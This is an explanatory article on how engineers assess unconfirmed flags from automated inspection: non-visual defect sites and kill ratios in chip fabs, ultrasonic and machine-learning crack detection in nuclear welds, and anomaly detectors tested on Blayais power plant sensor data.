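Engineers can learn from non-visual sites even when they can't explain each one. In *Use of 22 nm Litho SEM non-visual defect data* (2012), Boye, Penny and colleagues at IBM studied sites flagged after lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern in a light-sensitive film. They found that the defects came from on or below the surfaces of the films laid down just before lithography, and from inside the lithographic films.

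They concluded that the non-visual rate reflects the quality of the process up to and including lithography, and that a factory should immediately look for the cause of that rate. Boye, Knupp and Ghaskadvi (2013) made the same argument in a journal version of the study.

If the non-visual rate on a layer doubled overnight, something would have changed in the wafers or the tools, even if nobody could say which flags were real. A lower detection threshold or a drifting microscope stage would raise the rate even if the wafers had not changed, so the rate is a reliable warning about the wafers only if the factory keeps its inspection settings fixed and checks the alignment.

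### Defects that appear in no image

"Non-visual" has another meaning in chip making. In an account of a 2002 survey of eight large chipmakers, published by the optics research society SPIE, a non-visual defect is one that makes a chip fail its final electrical test but that optical tools cannot detect during production. It may be too small, or it may leave nothing physical to photograph. Unlike an SEM non-visual site, which a tool has flagged but the microscope doesn't confirm, this kind of defect may not be flagged at all until the chip fails.

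A case at Samsung shows how engineers can trace a non-visual defect. In *Detection and elimination of a yield-critical non-visual residue defect*, Lee, Kang and colleagues describe wafers on which the dies that failed the final test formed an arc across the top. The type of failure pointed to the steps that build the transistor gates and the insulating spacers beside them, but optical inspection of those steps showed no matching pattern.

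The engineers then scanned wafers after several of the steps with a probe that measures work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. A layer of contamination less than one molecule thick can change the work function without scattering any light. After the spacers had been etched and cleaned, the probe showed strong spots near the top of the wafer, where the dies were failing.

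That match alone was not conclusive, because any problem affecting the top of the wafer could have produced it. The engineers suspected the cleaning machine. It lifted wafers out of its bath in a fixed orientation, with rinse water flowing from the bottom to the top, so the top might be getting a poorer rinse. To test this, they loaded some wafers turned by 90 degrees. The spots and the arc of failed dies both moved by 90 degrees.

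The rotation showed that the cleaning step caused both patterns. It did not prove that the residue made the chips fail, since poor rinsing might have left the residue and also damaged the chips in another way. Samsung's electrical measurements and device modelling supported the residue explanation by showing that a negatively charged contaminant was consistent with both the failures and the probe readings. When the factory switched to a machine that cleans one wafer at a time, the spots and the arc disappeared and more chips worked.

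Three of the article's six authors worked for Qcept, which makes the probe. Semiconductor Engineering's *Non-visual defect inspection gives fabs better eyes, new insights* reports other successes, including a memory-chip process whose output of saleable dies rose by 20%, but it also relies on a Qcept executive. Published successes don't show how often the probe finds patterns unrelated to chip failures. The rotated wafers are better evidence because the engineers predicted the result.

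A second instrument can settle a disagreement only if it responds to the property that the suspected defect changes. A sharper optical image would not have helped Samsung. Sometimes an electron microscope is the right choice. In *SEM review and discrete inspection of optically invisible defects* (2002), Hinschberger, Gombar and colleagues used one at an STMicroelectronics factory in France to look for faults such as disconnected metal plugs, which are often undetectable with light. Their technique, voltage contrast, makes a disconnected part look brighter or darker than its neighbours because its electrical charge differs.

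### Judging a class of flags by electrical test

The final test can also show whether a group of flags matters when nobody can judge them individually. Engineers calculate a kill ratio, which *A mathematical model for defect impact* (1999) defines as the probability that a particle of a given size, found at a given inspection step, will make the device fail.

Suppose 90% of dies without a certain kind of flag work, and 70% of dies with one work. A flagged die works only if it escapes all the ordinary causes of failure and also survives whatever the flag marks. If K is the kill ratio and the two risks are independent,

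0.70 = 0.90 × (1 − K), so K = 1 − 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.22.

Of 1,000 flagged dies, 700 worked, but 900 would have worked without the flagged condition. The condition therefore caused 200 of those 900 to fail, or 22%. Another 100 flagged dies would have failed anyway, and the calculation doesn't show which of the 300 failures the condition caused.

A kill ratio of 22% also doesn't mean that 22% of the flags are real. Every flag might mark a real defect that kills about one die in five, or most flags might be noise and a few might mark defects that nearly always kill. To learn whether the microscope misses important defects, a factory can calculate the ratio separately for sites where the microscope shows a defect and sites where it doesn't. The table splits the same 1,000 hypothetical dies this way, with one flag on each die.

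| Flagged dies | Number | Number that work | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope shows a defect | 600 | 360 (60%) | 33% |
| Microscope shows nothing | 400 | 340 (85%) | 6% |
| All flagged dies | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 22% |

Most of the non-visual flags in this example are harmless, but about 20 of the 400 dies failed that would otherwise have worked. These failures are evidence of real defects in the group, even though none has been seen under the microscope.

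An electrical test of all the dies avoids the verification bias in Pratt & Whitney's figures. The bias can still return if engineers review only the most alarming sites under the microscope, so they should choose the sites for the comparison at random.

### What can distort the kill ratio

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. With 1,000 flagged dies and many more unflagged ones, the 95% range around 22% is roughly 19% to 25%. With only 50 flagged dies, it is about 8% to 36%.

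The comparison also assumes that flagged and unflagged dies are equally likely to fail for other reasons. Flags often cluster in one part of a wafer, where dies may fail more often anyway. If most of the flagged dies were near the edge, where only 78% of unflagged dies work, the correct ratio would be 1 − 0.70 / 0.78, or about 10%. Location would then account for more than half of the apparent damage. Engineers can reduce this error by comparing dies from the same region of the same wafers.

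In *Accuracy of yield impact calculation based on kill ratio*, Ono, Iwata and Watanabe (2002) used simulated wafer maps, in which the cause of every failure was known, to test estimates of how many dies each kind of defect had ruined. The estimates were inaccurate when parametric faults (electrical properties outside their allowed range) caused many of the failures, or when the inspection report listed many harmless defects. A factory that lowers its threshold to avoid missing anything may therefore make it harder to learn which flags matter.

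On memory chips, engineers can match defects to individual failed bits, but they have to decide how close a defect must be to count as the cause. They often allow a larger distance because the inspection map and the electrical map don't line up perfectly. Patterson and Hansen (2002), in *The impact of tolerance on kill ratio estimation for memory*, point out that the chance of a coincidental match rises with the square of that distance, so doubling it makes such matches about four times as likely. The estimate of how many defects cause failures then includes some that did not. They developed a new estimator to correct for this.

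In *Process Control Method for Accelerating LED Manufacturing Yield, Agility, and Profitability*, Chen uses kill ratios to select the sizes and types of defect that matter, then counts only those. In his example of 20 wafers, this count is a good predictor of how many dies work, while the total number of defects is a poor one. Chen, who worked for KLA-Tencor, made up the figures for illustration, so they are not evidence that the method works.

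Even the electrical test can be wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology’s Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* describes good chips that fail because of dirty probes or worn sockets. These false failures cancel out of the kill ratio if they affect the same share of good dies in both groups, but not if a bad probe mostly touches the flagged dies.

Errors in the other direction are harder to correct, because a damaged die can pass the test and fail later in a customer's product. Semiconductor Digest shows a wafer with a visible Z-shaped scratch, where some of the scratched dies passed, and warns that heat and electrical stress could make such chips fail. According to KLA's *Process Watch*, factories make their tools less sensitive when past tests suggest that small defects don't reduce the number of working chips. That may be reasonable for chips in a cheap gadget, but for chips in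 a car the factory would also need records of failures in use.

### Filters trained on microscope images

Factories increasingly use machine learning to sort flags and microscope images, and the results depend on who or what supplied the labels. In *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Huang, Sieg and colleagues (2025) adapted a general image model at IBM using more than 7,400 microscope images that people had labelled by hand. After training on 15 or fewer labelled images of each type, the model was over 90% accurate at telling 11 types of defect apart. All of these defects appeared in microscope images, so the result does not show how to judge a flag when the microscope shows no defect.

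Other filters work on the optical flags themselves. A KLA patent by Liang, Plihal and colleagues (2021), *Semiconductor hot-spot and process-window discovery combining optical and electron-beam inspection*, describes one. The microscope images a sample of the flagged sites, and software classifies each image as a defect of interest or a nuisance. Those classifications train a filter for the remaining flags, so the filter depends on what the microscope can show even though it works on optical data.

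The software in the 2017 KLA-Tencor application subtracts a reference microscope image from the image of the flagged site and measures the remaining differences, such as those in height and brightness. If all the measurements fall within the narrow ranges typical of non-visual sites, the software classifies the site as non-visual and separates it from the "real defects". But according to the application, non-visual defects can still make a device fail electrically. Grouping these sites is useful, but treating the whole group as false would contradict that description.

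Suppose a factory did that with the 400 non-visual flags in the table and trained a filter on the labels. The filter would learn to discard flags like those on the 20 dies that failed. If engineers tested it against other labels made the same way, discarding such flags would count as correct. Engineers would check fewer of these sites under the microscope, and the factory's false-alarm rate would appear to fall. The chips would still fail, but the engineers would have lost an early warning of the cause.

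The accuracy figures companies publish don't rule this out. Applied Materials says that real defects are often 5% or less of the sites sent for review and that its deep learning system extracts them with nearly 100% accuracy. If 500 of 10,000 sites were real defects, a program that called every site a nuisance would be 95% accurate. A program with 99% accuracy would make 100 errors, and if all of them were missed defects, it would miss a fifth of the real ones. Onto Innovation (2026) claims a 95% cut in nuisance flags caused by lighting effects, without any loss of sensitivity. Checking such a claim would require examining a sample of the flags the filter removed.

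*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that overly aggressive filtering may suppress real defects. It cites a semiconductor inspection system by Haddad and colleagues whose final stage accepted sound units with 98.2% precision, so 18 of every 1,000 accepted units were labelled defective. Any defects the labellers missed in the accepted units would add to that number.

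Disagreement between old and new software does not show which is better. Shisheer Kotha of the memory-chip maker Micron told a conference in India that the company's AI gave very different results from its existing classification system (Kumar, 2026, *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*). The AI might be finding defects that the old system missed, or raising more false alarms.

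Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Models Transform Defect Inspection And Review, But Can Fail To Scale* reports that real defects are often too rare to supply enough training images, so engineers add simulated ones. Simulation can supply more examples of defects that engineers already understand, but it can't reveal what is under the film at an unexplained site. Semiconductor Engineering's article on false defects argues that factories must check inspection models against electrical results. For non-visual sites, that means labelling them "unresolved" until the dies have been tested, and sending a random sample of the flags that the filter would discard to the microscope and the final test. If the dies with discarded flags fail more often than comparable dies without flags, the filter is probably removing real defects.

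## Welds in nuclear plants: testing the detector on known flaws

Chip factories can test every die at the end of production, but nuclear power plants have no equivalent test for the welds that join their pipes and vessels. A weld may hold back hot, radioactive water under high pressure. To cut it open, the operator would have to shut down and drain that part of the plant, then replace the weld. So when software flags a crack that an expert can't see, the operator can rarely open the weld to check whether the crack is real.

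The nuclear industry tests its inspection systems beforehand on spare welds with known flaws. If a system finds nearly all the flaws and raises few false alarms, its flags on welds in the plant deserve more trust. How much more depends on how closely the flagged weld resembles the test welds.

### How ultrasound finds a crack

An ultrasonic probe sends short pulses of sound into the steel, usually at an angle. A crack reflects part of each pulse, because sound barely crosses the gap between its faces. The delay before the echo returns gives the distance to the crack:

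distance = speed of sound × delay / 2.

Shear waves, which shake the metal sideways, travel through steel at about 3.2 mm per microsecond, so an echo that returns after 20 microseconds comes from 32 mm away. As the probe moves along the weld, software places the echoes side by side to form an image in which a crack appears as a bright patch.

Metal without cracks produces echoes too. Sound reflects from the ridge at the root of the weld and from the boundary where two metals meet. It also scatters from the grains, the small crystals that make up the steel. At a typical frequency of 1.8 megahertz, a shear wave has a wavelength of about 1.8 mm, which is comparable to the size of the coarse grains in some stainless steel welds. A higher frequency would show smaller cracks but scatter more. The grains can also bend the beam, so an echo from a harmless edge appears in the wrong place.

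The problem is worst in dissimilar metal welds, which join two different metals, such as carbon steel and stainless steel. In *Improvement of ultrasonic testing of dissimilar metal welds*, Leskelä attributes the difficulty to the welds' complicated shapes, large grains and internal boundaries, and to the cracks, which are often tight and branching. A tight crack may return a weaker echo than the harmless features around it.

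Inspectors therefore can't simply count every loud echo as a crack. *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2021) describes how an inspector looks for an explanation of any unusual reflection. An echo from the weld root, for example, should continue along most of the weld, while a crack should produce an echo only where it is. The fan blade inspectors reasoned similarly, and accepted harmless explanations that were wrong.

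### Measuring the probability of detection

To measure how often a system finds cracks, testers prepare some test pieces with flaws and others without. They have an inspector or a program examine the pieces without revealing which are which. Testers record a hit or a miss for each flaw and count the false calls on sound metal. The probability of detection (POD) is the share of flaws of a given size that the system finds. It is sensitivity measured separately for each size.

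Suppose a system faces 29 flaws of one size and finds them all. If it really found only 90% of such flaws, the chance of 29 hits in 29 trials would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A system that finds only 90% of flaws of a given size has a 0.047 chance of finding all 29 in a test. Since this is below 5%, testers can claim with 95% confidence that a system that finds all 29 would find at least 90% of flaws of that size. With 28 flaws the chance would be 0.052, so 29 is the smallest number that supports the claim. If the system misses one flaw, it must find 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

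The 95% means that a system that finds 90% of flaws or fewer has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system is good enough. Many good systems also fail the test, because a system that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. A program that flagged every piece of metal would score 29 out of 29, so a perfect score means little without the number of false calls.

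Real cracks come in many sizes, so testers usually fit a curve to all the hits and misses:

logit(POD) = b0 + b1 ln(size).

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of detection, ln(POD / (1 − POD)). The fitting procedure finds the values of b0 and b1 that make the observed hits and misses most likely. If these are b0 = −2 and b1 = 3, with crack depth in millimetres, doubling the depth multiplies the odds of detection by 2³, or 8. POD reaches 90% when the logit is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197, so ln(size) = (2.197 + 2) / 3 = 1.399, which is a depth of about 4.05 mm.

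The true curve may be lower than the fitted one, because the test includes a limited number of flaws. Testers therefore calculate a lower 95% confidence bound for the curve and report the flaw size at which this bound reaches 90%, written as a90/95. A test with fewer flaws usually gives a larger a90/95, even if the system is just as good.

Testers can measure a curve for the expert as well as for the software. The expert's curve shows how strongly a failure to confirm a flag counts as evidence against it. The next table assumes that the expert has the curve above and passes 95% of sound welds, and that before the recheck there is a 50% chance that the flag marks a crack of the depth shown.

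| Suspected crack depth | Expert's chance of finding it | Chance of a crack if the expert sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 12% | 48% |
| 2 mm | 52% | 34% |
| 4 mm | 90% | 10% |
| 8 mm | 99% | 1.5% |

If this expert finds nothing, an 8 mm crack is very unlikely, but a 1 mm crack is almost as likely as before. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the inspection report records only "not confirmed".

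How easy a crack is to find also depends on more than its size. While preparing test data for *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) noticed that cracks made by repeated heating and cooling gave much weaker echoes than cracks of the same nominal size that formed as molten metal hardened (solidification cracks). A detection curve measured on solidification cracks would overstate how well a system finds cracks made by heating and cooling. The researchers also point out that the flaws in qualification tests are generally designed to be detectable. A full curve also needs flaws that people miss.

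Even when a test piece is known to contain a flaw, the flaw's size can be uncertain. The researchers had planned to cut open the test pieces and measure the cracks, but they postponed this and had to use the manufacturer's estimates from similar cracks. Those estimates put one crack at 6.7 mm deep, give or take 3 mm.

### A neural network and human inspectors on the same scans

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, described their work as the first published direct comparison between human inspectors and machine learning on this kind of task. They scanned a weld in a stainless steel pipe with three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The Finnish company Trueflaw had made the cracks by heating and cooling the metal.

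Three cracks are far too few to train a neural network, so the team used virtual flaws. Software extracted the echo of each crack from the scan, inserted it at other places along the weld, and weakened the echoes to imitate smaller cracks. This produced 20,000 images for training and validation. The software also copied and pasted sections of weld without flaws, to keep the network from learning to recognise the editing instead of the cracks.

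Three experienced inspectors and the network then examined the same 200 new images, 86 of which contained a crack. The detection sizes in the table are the paper's estimates of the smallest crack each could find reliably.

| Who examined the images | Detection size | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Neural network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

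Detection size should be judged together with false calls, because an inspector who marks many places will hit some cracks by chance. Inspector 2 had the best detection size of the three inspectors but made more than four false calls per image. The researchers suggest that excessive false calls may explain why one inspector's hits did not depend on crack size in the expected way.

The network found every crack, so there were no misses from which to estimate a detection limit. Its figure of 0.9 mm is instead the size of the smallest crack in the test, whereas the other figures are estimated limits. In an earlier test with different images, people on an advanced inspection course mostly achieved an a90/95 between 1 and 2.5 mm, with fewer than 30 false calls, so the best of them was close to the network.

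A more serious weakness is that every crack in the training and test images came from the same three physical cracks. If the 86 cracked images had shown 86 independent cracks, a perfect score would support a detection rate of at least 96.6% with 95% confidence. Detecting three out of three cracks supports a rate of only at least 37%, at the same confidence. The 37% figure is too low for these three cracks, since the network did find their echoes against varied backgrounds, but the test could not show how well the network would detect other cracks.

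Virkkunen and colleagues did not expect the network to work for general crack detection without modification, and they noted that a standard for such tests calls for dozens of cracks to capture natural variation. They first called the network's performance superhuman but later reduced the claim to human-level. They also acknowledged that the network might have memorised the weld background or picked up traces of the inserted flaws. Trueflaw, which sells inspection software, supplied both the cracks and the initial network.

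In a 2021 study by Koskinen and colleagues, the network at first learned the pattern of the one weld they had scanned, which would have made it useless on any other. They fixed this by showing it half the weld at a time, from many positions, so the background kept changing. The network then did well on flaws larger than those in its training data. Its performance on other types of flaw depended on whether it had learned from solidification cracks, machined notches or simulated flaws.

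For *Virtual round robin* (2021), the same team (Virkkunen, Koskinen and Jessen-Juhler) tested more inspectors by sending recorded scans with virtual flaws to several countries. Twelve inspectors returned results. One file contained no flaws, but no inspector identified it as flawless. Some inspectors also missed large cracks, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Several laboratories later analysed the data and got different detection curves, because they used different statistical methods.

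The second round robin, in 2021 and 2022, used scans with many beam angles instead of one. False calls fell, perhaps because the inspectors had more evidence to help them rule out harmless echoes. Only five sets of results came back, and the machine learning model in the comparison had not been optimised for the data. The researchers warn against treating its score as a measure of what machine learning can do.

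### Flaws that the software has not learned

In the United States, the Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories have tested machine learning on physical test welds for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear plants. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Trueflaw's commercial system on dissimilar metal welds. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that there were 40. The 95% range was 81% to 99%, so the result does not show that the system finds at least 90% of flaws.

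Only 44% of the software's flags were correct. It detected 37 flaws and raised about 47 false flags, even after the graders had removed duplicate flags for the same flaw. Test pieces contain many more flaws than ordinary welds. If the same length of weld contained one flaw instead of 40, and the software found it but still raised 47 false flags, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. According to Elen's later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, a second version of the software found every flaw but raised more false flags than the first.

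The laboratories' own experiments show how much the choice of flaws matters. The laboratories trained a neural network on images of a steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on two stainless steel pipes. Each pipe had three cracks made by heating and cooling, and one also had four saw cuts.

| Test pipe | Images with a flaw | Flawed images found | Images without a flaw | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
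| Cracks only | 128 | 0 | 352 | 0 |
| Cracks and saw cuts | 270 | 262 | 327 | 0 |

The network classified every image from the first pipe as free of flaws and was still 73% accurate, because 73% of those images had none. On the second pipe, it found 97% of the flawed images.

Saw cuts alone can't explain the good result on the second pipe unless they appeared in nearly all the flawed images. Crack size doesn't explain the difference either, since the deepest cracks in both pipes went about 65% of the way through the wall. The results don't isolate the cause, but Elen and colleagues conclude that varied training data is important for accuracy. Testing only the second pipe would not have revealed that the network could fail completely on the first.

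Virtual flaws do not fully solve this problem. *A review of synthetic and augmented training data for machine learning* (2023) warns that common ways of multiplying training images do not increase the variety of the data. Ten thousand altered copies of three cracks can train a network to recognise those cracks at different strengths and positions, but they include no crack that branches differently.

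### Rules for qualifying the software

In Europe, plants must show that an inspection system works before they rely on it. This is called qualification, and the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance on it. A conventional qualification combines practical trials with a technical justification, which is a written case, based on physics, modelling and earlier results, that the system will find the required flaws. Testers can therefore try the system on a few flaws that are physically hard to detect and argue that it will find easier ones too.

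That argument is weaker for a neural network, because nobody can fully explain from physics which echoes it will recognise. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore advises basing the justification more on experiments. It says that flaw types with few training examples may count as worst cases, even if people find them easily. Under this advice, a network trained on saw cuts would have to be tested on cracks before approval.

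Other recommendations are meant to keep the test valid. The developer must freeze the software so that the plant uses the same version that passed. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but the plant can't use that copy's results until it has been requalified. The practical trials should be blind and use data the developer has never seen, to reveal whether the network has merely memorised its training examples.

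ENIQ also recommends watching the false-call rate after approval. Sound metal is much more common than cracked metal, so a network given unfamiliar data has many more chances to raise a false flag than to miss a flaw. A sudden rise in flags that experts can't confirm may therefore be the first sign that the weld or the probe differs from those in the test. But the false-call rate doesn't always rise when a network fails. The saw-cut network missed every crack in the first pipe and raised no false flags.

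These recommendations still appear to be current, since ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) added the 2021 document to its table of recommended practices. A guide from the American standards body ASTM (2021) also covers only software whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification, and excludes systems that continue to learn.

The NRC has described its research as a technical basis for reviewing plants' requests to use automated analysis and for related changes to the industry's inspection code. In 2025 Elen and colleagues reported that some systems were close to passing the performance tests required for inspecting the openings in the top of a reactor vessel. They also wrote that current work concentrates on software that assists analysts rather than fully automated inspection.

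Part of the demand comes from a shortage of inspectors. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023), written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the NRC, notes that the number of qualified inspectors is falling. Those who remain can also get tired. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, told EPRI Journal that analysts work in shifts around the clock, going through large amounts of data one click at a time.

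### When inspectors trust the software too much

Tired analysts have good reason to welcome the software's help, but they may stop checking its results properly. ENIQ considers four ways of dividing the work. A person can analyse all the data, with the software as a separate second check. The software can highlight suspicious areas while the person still examines everything. The person can examine only the areas the software has flagged, or the software can do the whole analysis alone.

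ENIQ concludes that plants should qualify the software in all four cases, even when it serves only as a second check on a person's full analysis. Its reason is that the software's results could influence the person even when the two analyses are meant to be independent. This is a reasonable precaution, but ENIQ gives no measurements of how often inspectors accept a program's mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the software finds 90% of cracks, an inspector working alone finds 80%, and their errors are independent.

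| How they work together | Cracks found |
|---|---|
| The inspector examines everything, and the plant acts on either finding | 98% |
| The inspector accepts the software's verdict every time | 90% |
| The inspector examines only flagged areas and dismisses any flag that he can't confirm | 72% |

In the second row, the inspector adds nothing. In the third, the pair finds fewer cracks than the inspector would alone, because both the detector and the inspector must catch a crack for it to count as found. The procedure on paper could be the same in the first two rows. An inspector who intends to examine everything may gradually pay less attention to unflagged areas, and the plant's records would not show the change.

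Too little trust is also dangerous. If most flags are harmless, as they were in the tests of Trueflaw's system, inspectors may get used to dismissing them. The fan blade inspectors got used to dismissing faint warm spots in the same way.

To find out whether inspectors trust the software too much or too little, testers have to test the two together. They could give inspectors recorded scans with known flaws, once with the software's output and once without it. Some of the output should be wrong on purpose, with flags on sound metal and no flags on certain cracks. Inspectors rely on the software too much if they miss more of the unflagged cracks with it than without it. If they reject correct flags on cracks they reported when working alone, they trust it too little. The scans should come in a different order each time, with enough time between sessions that inspectors don't remember them.

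### From a test score to a single flag

*A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) explains that qualification generally ends with a statement about whether there is high confidence in an inspection system's capability. The statement applies to a specified system, component and range of defects, so the test supports a flag only if the flag falls within those limits.

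An expert can check whether the test results apply to a flagged weld by comparing it with the test pieces. The metals, wall thickness, weld shape, probe settings, and position and strength of the echo should all be similar. If they are, the operator can combine the measured detection and false-call rates with an estimate of how common cracks are in such welds to calculate the probability that a flag is real. If that probability is 80%, about 16 of 20 such flags would be real and four would be false, but the operator couldn't tell from the test score which four.

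The operator still has to investigate each flag or treat it as a crack. An expert who finds nothing can lower the estimated probability of a crack, but the calculation in the opening section assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the software's. That assumption may be wrong, because Virkkunen and colleagues found that the same physical crack was difficult for both the inspectors and the network.

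If the flag is unlike anything in the test, its predictive value is unknown. ENIQ expects false calls to rise on unfamiliar data, so the software may be responding to a grain pattern it has never seen. But the expert's record also comes from familiar flaws, so it does not show that the expert would have recognised an unfamiliar crack.

Virtual flaws can test experts on the disputed weld itself. The operator could insert crack echoes of different strengths into copies of the weld's scan, mix them with unaltered copies, and ask experts who haven't seen the case to examine them. If the experts find nearly all the inserted cracks but see nothing at the flagged spot, there is probably no crack of that kind there. If they miss most of the inserted cracks, their failure to confirm the flag is only weak evidence against it. The result would apply only to cracks whose echoes resemble the inserted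 ones.

For a more unusual signal, the operator needs new measurements from the weld. A scan from the other side or at a different angle may distinguish a crack from an echo caused by the weld's shape. Engineers can also build a test piece with the suspected kind of flaw and check whether it produces the same signal. If the plant can safely keep running, a later scan with the same settings can show whether the echo has grown, although a stable echo could still come from a crack that has stopped growing.

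## Power plant sensors: alarms scored as false that may have been real

Faults in running equipment often don't last, unlike a crack in a weld, which an operator who doubts the flag can scan again. By the time anyone investigates an alarm, staff may have cleared a blockage or a loose connection may be working again, leaving the expert with only records to go on.

The French electricity company EDF has tested anomaly detectors on power plant sensor records. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 detectors on 25 years of data from the Blayais nuclear plant. Some of the alarms scored as false coincided with real events.

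### Clogged filters at Blayais

Blayais has four reactors and draws its cooling water from the estuary where the Garonne and Dordogne rivers meet the Atlantic. Decaying leaves can clog the filters and trigger a scram, an automatic shutdown of the reactor. High river flow carries the leaves towards the plant, and a low tide during a period of large tides brings them to the water intakes.

The data are 13 series of hourly readings from April 1996 to June 2021. Two series for each reactor record the pressure difference at its filter drums and the number of times that difference exceeded a threshold. The other five record wind speed, the flow of the two rivers, and the water level at two distances from the plant.

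EDF labelled 20 events that had triggered a scram, or emergency shutdown. These events fell into six periods. The detectors learned what was normal from the first quarter of the data, without the labels, although that quarter contained two of the periods. Nineteen detectors then stayed fixed, while the other ten, called streaming detectors, kept updating. The researchers scored them with a measure that combines predictive value and sensitivity across alarm thresholds. It credited alarms in the three days before a labelled event, but not alarms after it.

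A streaming detector called LODA had the best individual score, but the fixed detectors had a higher median score. Fixed detectors also usually did better in the team's larger benchmark on 17 other datasets, *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026). At Blayais, the plain average of all 29 detectors ranked among the top six methods. Averages of only the best detectors did better still, and one of them beat LODA, but choosing the best detectors requires labels. Most detectors found the two obvious clusters of scrams, but few found the three isolated scrams.

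### Three alarms that many detectors shared

Parrino and colleagues took the six highest peaks in each detector's score and looked for dates that many detectors shared. A detector that missed the isolated scrams still had six peaks, so some of them had to fall on other dates. The researchers then searched data from the ocean research institute Ifremer and the French nuclear safety authority for explanations of three shared false positives.

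On 20 March 2007, an especially large tide followed high river flow, which made clogging likely. The researchers suggest that staff may have intervened in time to prevent a scram. The alarms of 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013 coincided with scheduled shutdowns of reactor 1. Each alarm has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | March 2007 | July 2012 and July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The readings were ordinary, and the detectors overreacted | The readings were ordinary, and the shutdown was a coincidence |
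| Labelling error | The filters began to clog, and staff cleared them | The filters clogged, but a reactor that is already off can't scram |
| A real anomaly, but not clogging | The river and tide were unusual, and the filters stayed clear | The shutdown changed the readings |

For March 2007, the Ifremer data make a model error unlikely, but they don't show which of the other two explanations is right. The detectors' inputs included river flow and water level, so a second record of the river helps explain why the detectors reacted, but not whether leaves reached the filters. The pressure readings would be better evidence. If the pressure difference rose and then dropped while the river was still high, someone had probably cleaned a filter that was starting to clog. A maintenance log could confirm the cleaning, but the study cites neither the readings nor a log.

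*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports a drone experiment with the same problem. Its detector of blade damage caught all 12 faulty flights and raised one false alarm in six healthy ones. The flight that set off the false alarm had unusually high energy between 80 and 150 hertz throughout, which the paper interprets as a genuinely borderline condition. The extra energy may explain the alarm, but only an inspection of the drone could show whether anything was wrong with it.

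The shutdown schedule is stronger evidence about the July alarms because it doesn't come from the detectors' sensors. But it doesn't explain why the study names only two planned shutdowns in connection with shared alarms, when four reactors that shut down regularly for refuelling should have had dozens in 25 years. EDF could rerun the detectors without reactor 1's two series. If the July peaks disappeared, the cause would lie in that reactor's readings, and engineers could compare them with readings from its other shutdowns.

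Anyone who searches outside records after an alarm also risks finding a coincidence. Large tides come about every two weeks, so almost any date has one within a few days. A fairer test would first list every day with both high river flow and a large tide, then count how often the filters clogged and how often the detectors raised an alarm on those days.

### When staff prevent the fault

The Blayais labels record only scrams, so they omit any clogging that staff dealt with in time. Suppose a detector raises 15 alarms and the filters really are clogging in 10 of those cases. Its predictive value is 67%. If staff prevent six of the 10 scrams, only four alarms precede a labelled event, and the predictive value appears to be 27%. If staff prevent nine, it appears to be 7%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

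In December 2009, according to Enerzine, vegetation blocked the water intake for two reactors at Cruas, on the Rhône. A low-flow alarm led the operator to shut down one of them, which left a clear record of the response. If staff had cleared the vegetation without stopping the reactor, labels based on shutdowns would have counted the alarm as false.

A plant can avoid this error by labelling the condition of the filters instead of the outcome. Staff would record the pressure difference before cleaning the filters and the amount of debris they removed. Recording only that they cleaned the filters isn't enough, because they may do so as a precaution when the river is high.

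The labels also affect which detectors a plant chooses. If the filters did begin to clog in March 2007, the scoring penalised the detectors that flagged it, and a plant that chose by score would favour detectors that missed it. EDF has not yet put any of the 29 detectors into operation.

### How much agreement is worth

Parrino and colleagues conclude that combining detectors gives "a reliable proxy for the physical reality of an event". The July alarms partly support this, because many detectors agreed and something had happened, but it was a planned shutdown and probably not clogging. Low agreement is also poor evidence that nothing happened, since few detectors found the isolated scrams.

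The 29 detectors work in different ways. Some measure how far a stretch of data is from similar stretches, some measure how rare it is, and others try to predict or reconstruct the data and measure the error. This variety protects against a quirk of one design, but not against a broken gauge, because all the detectors read the same 13 series. It also doesn't protect against a shutdown, whose data may be far from similar stretches, rare and hard to predict.

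Suppose there is a 1% chance that the filters are clogging, and each detector flags 60% of clogging periods and 10% of other periods. One flag multiplies the odds by six and raises the chance to 5.7%. Flags from three independent detectors multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which raises the chance to 69%. But if all three detectors always respond to the same jump in pressure, the second and third flags add no information, and the chance stays at 5.7%. Most real groups of detectors fall between these two cases, and statistical models of dependent errors can estimate how much each additional flag should raise the chance.

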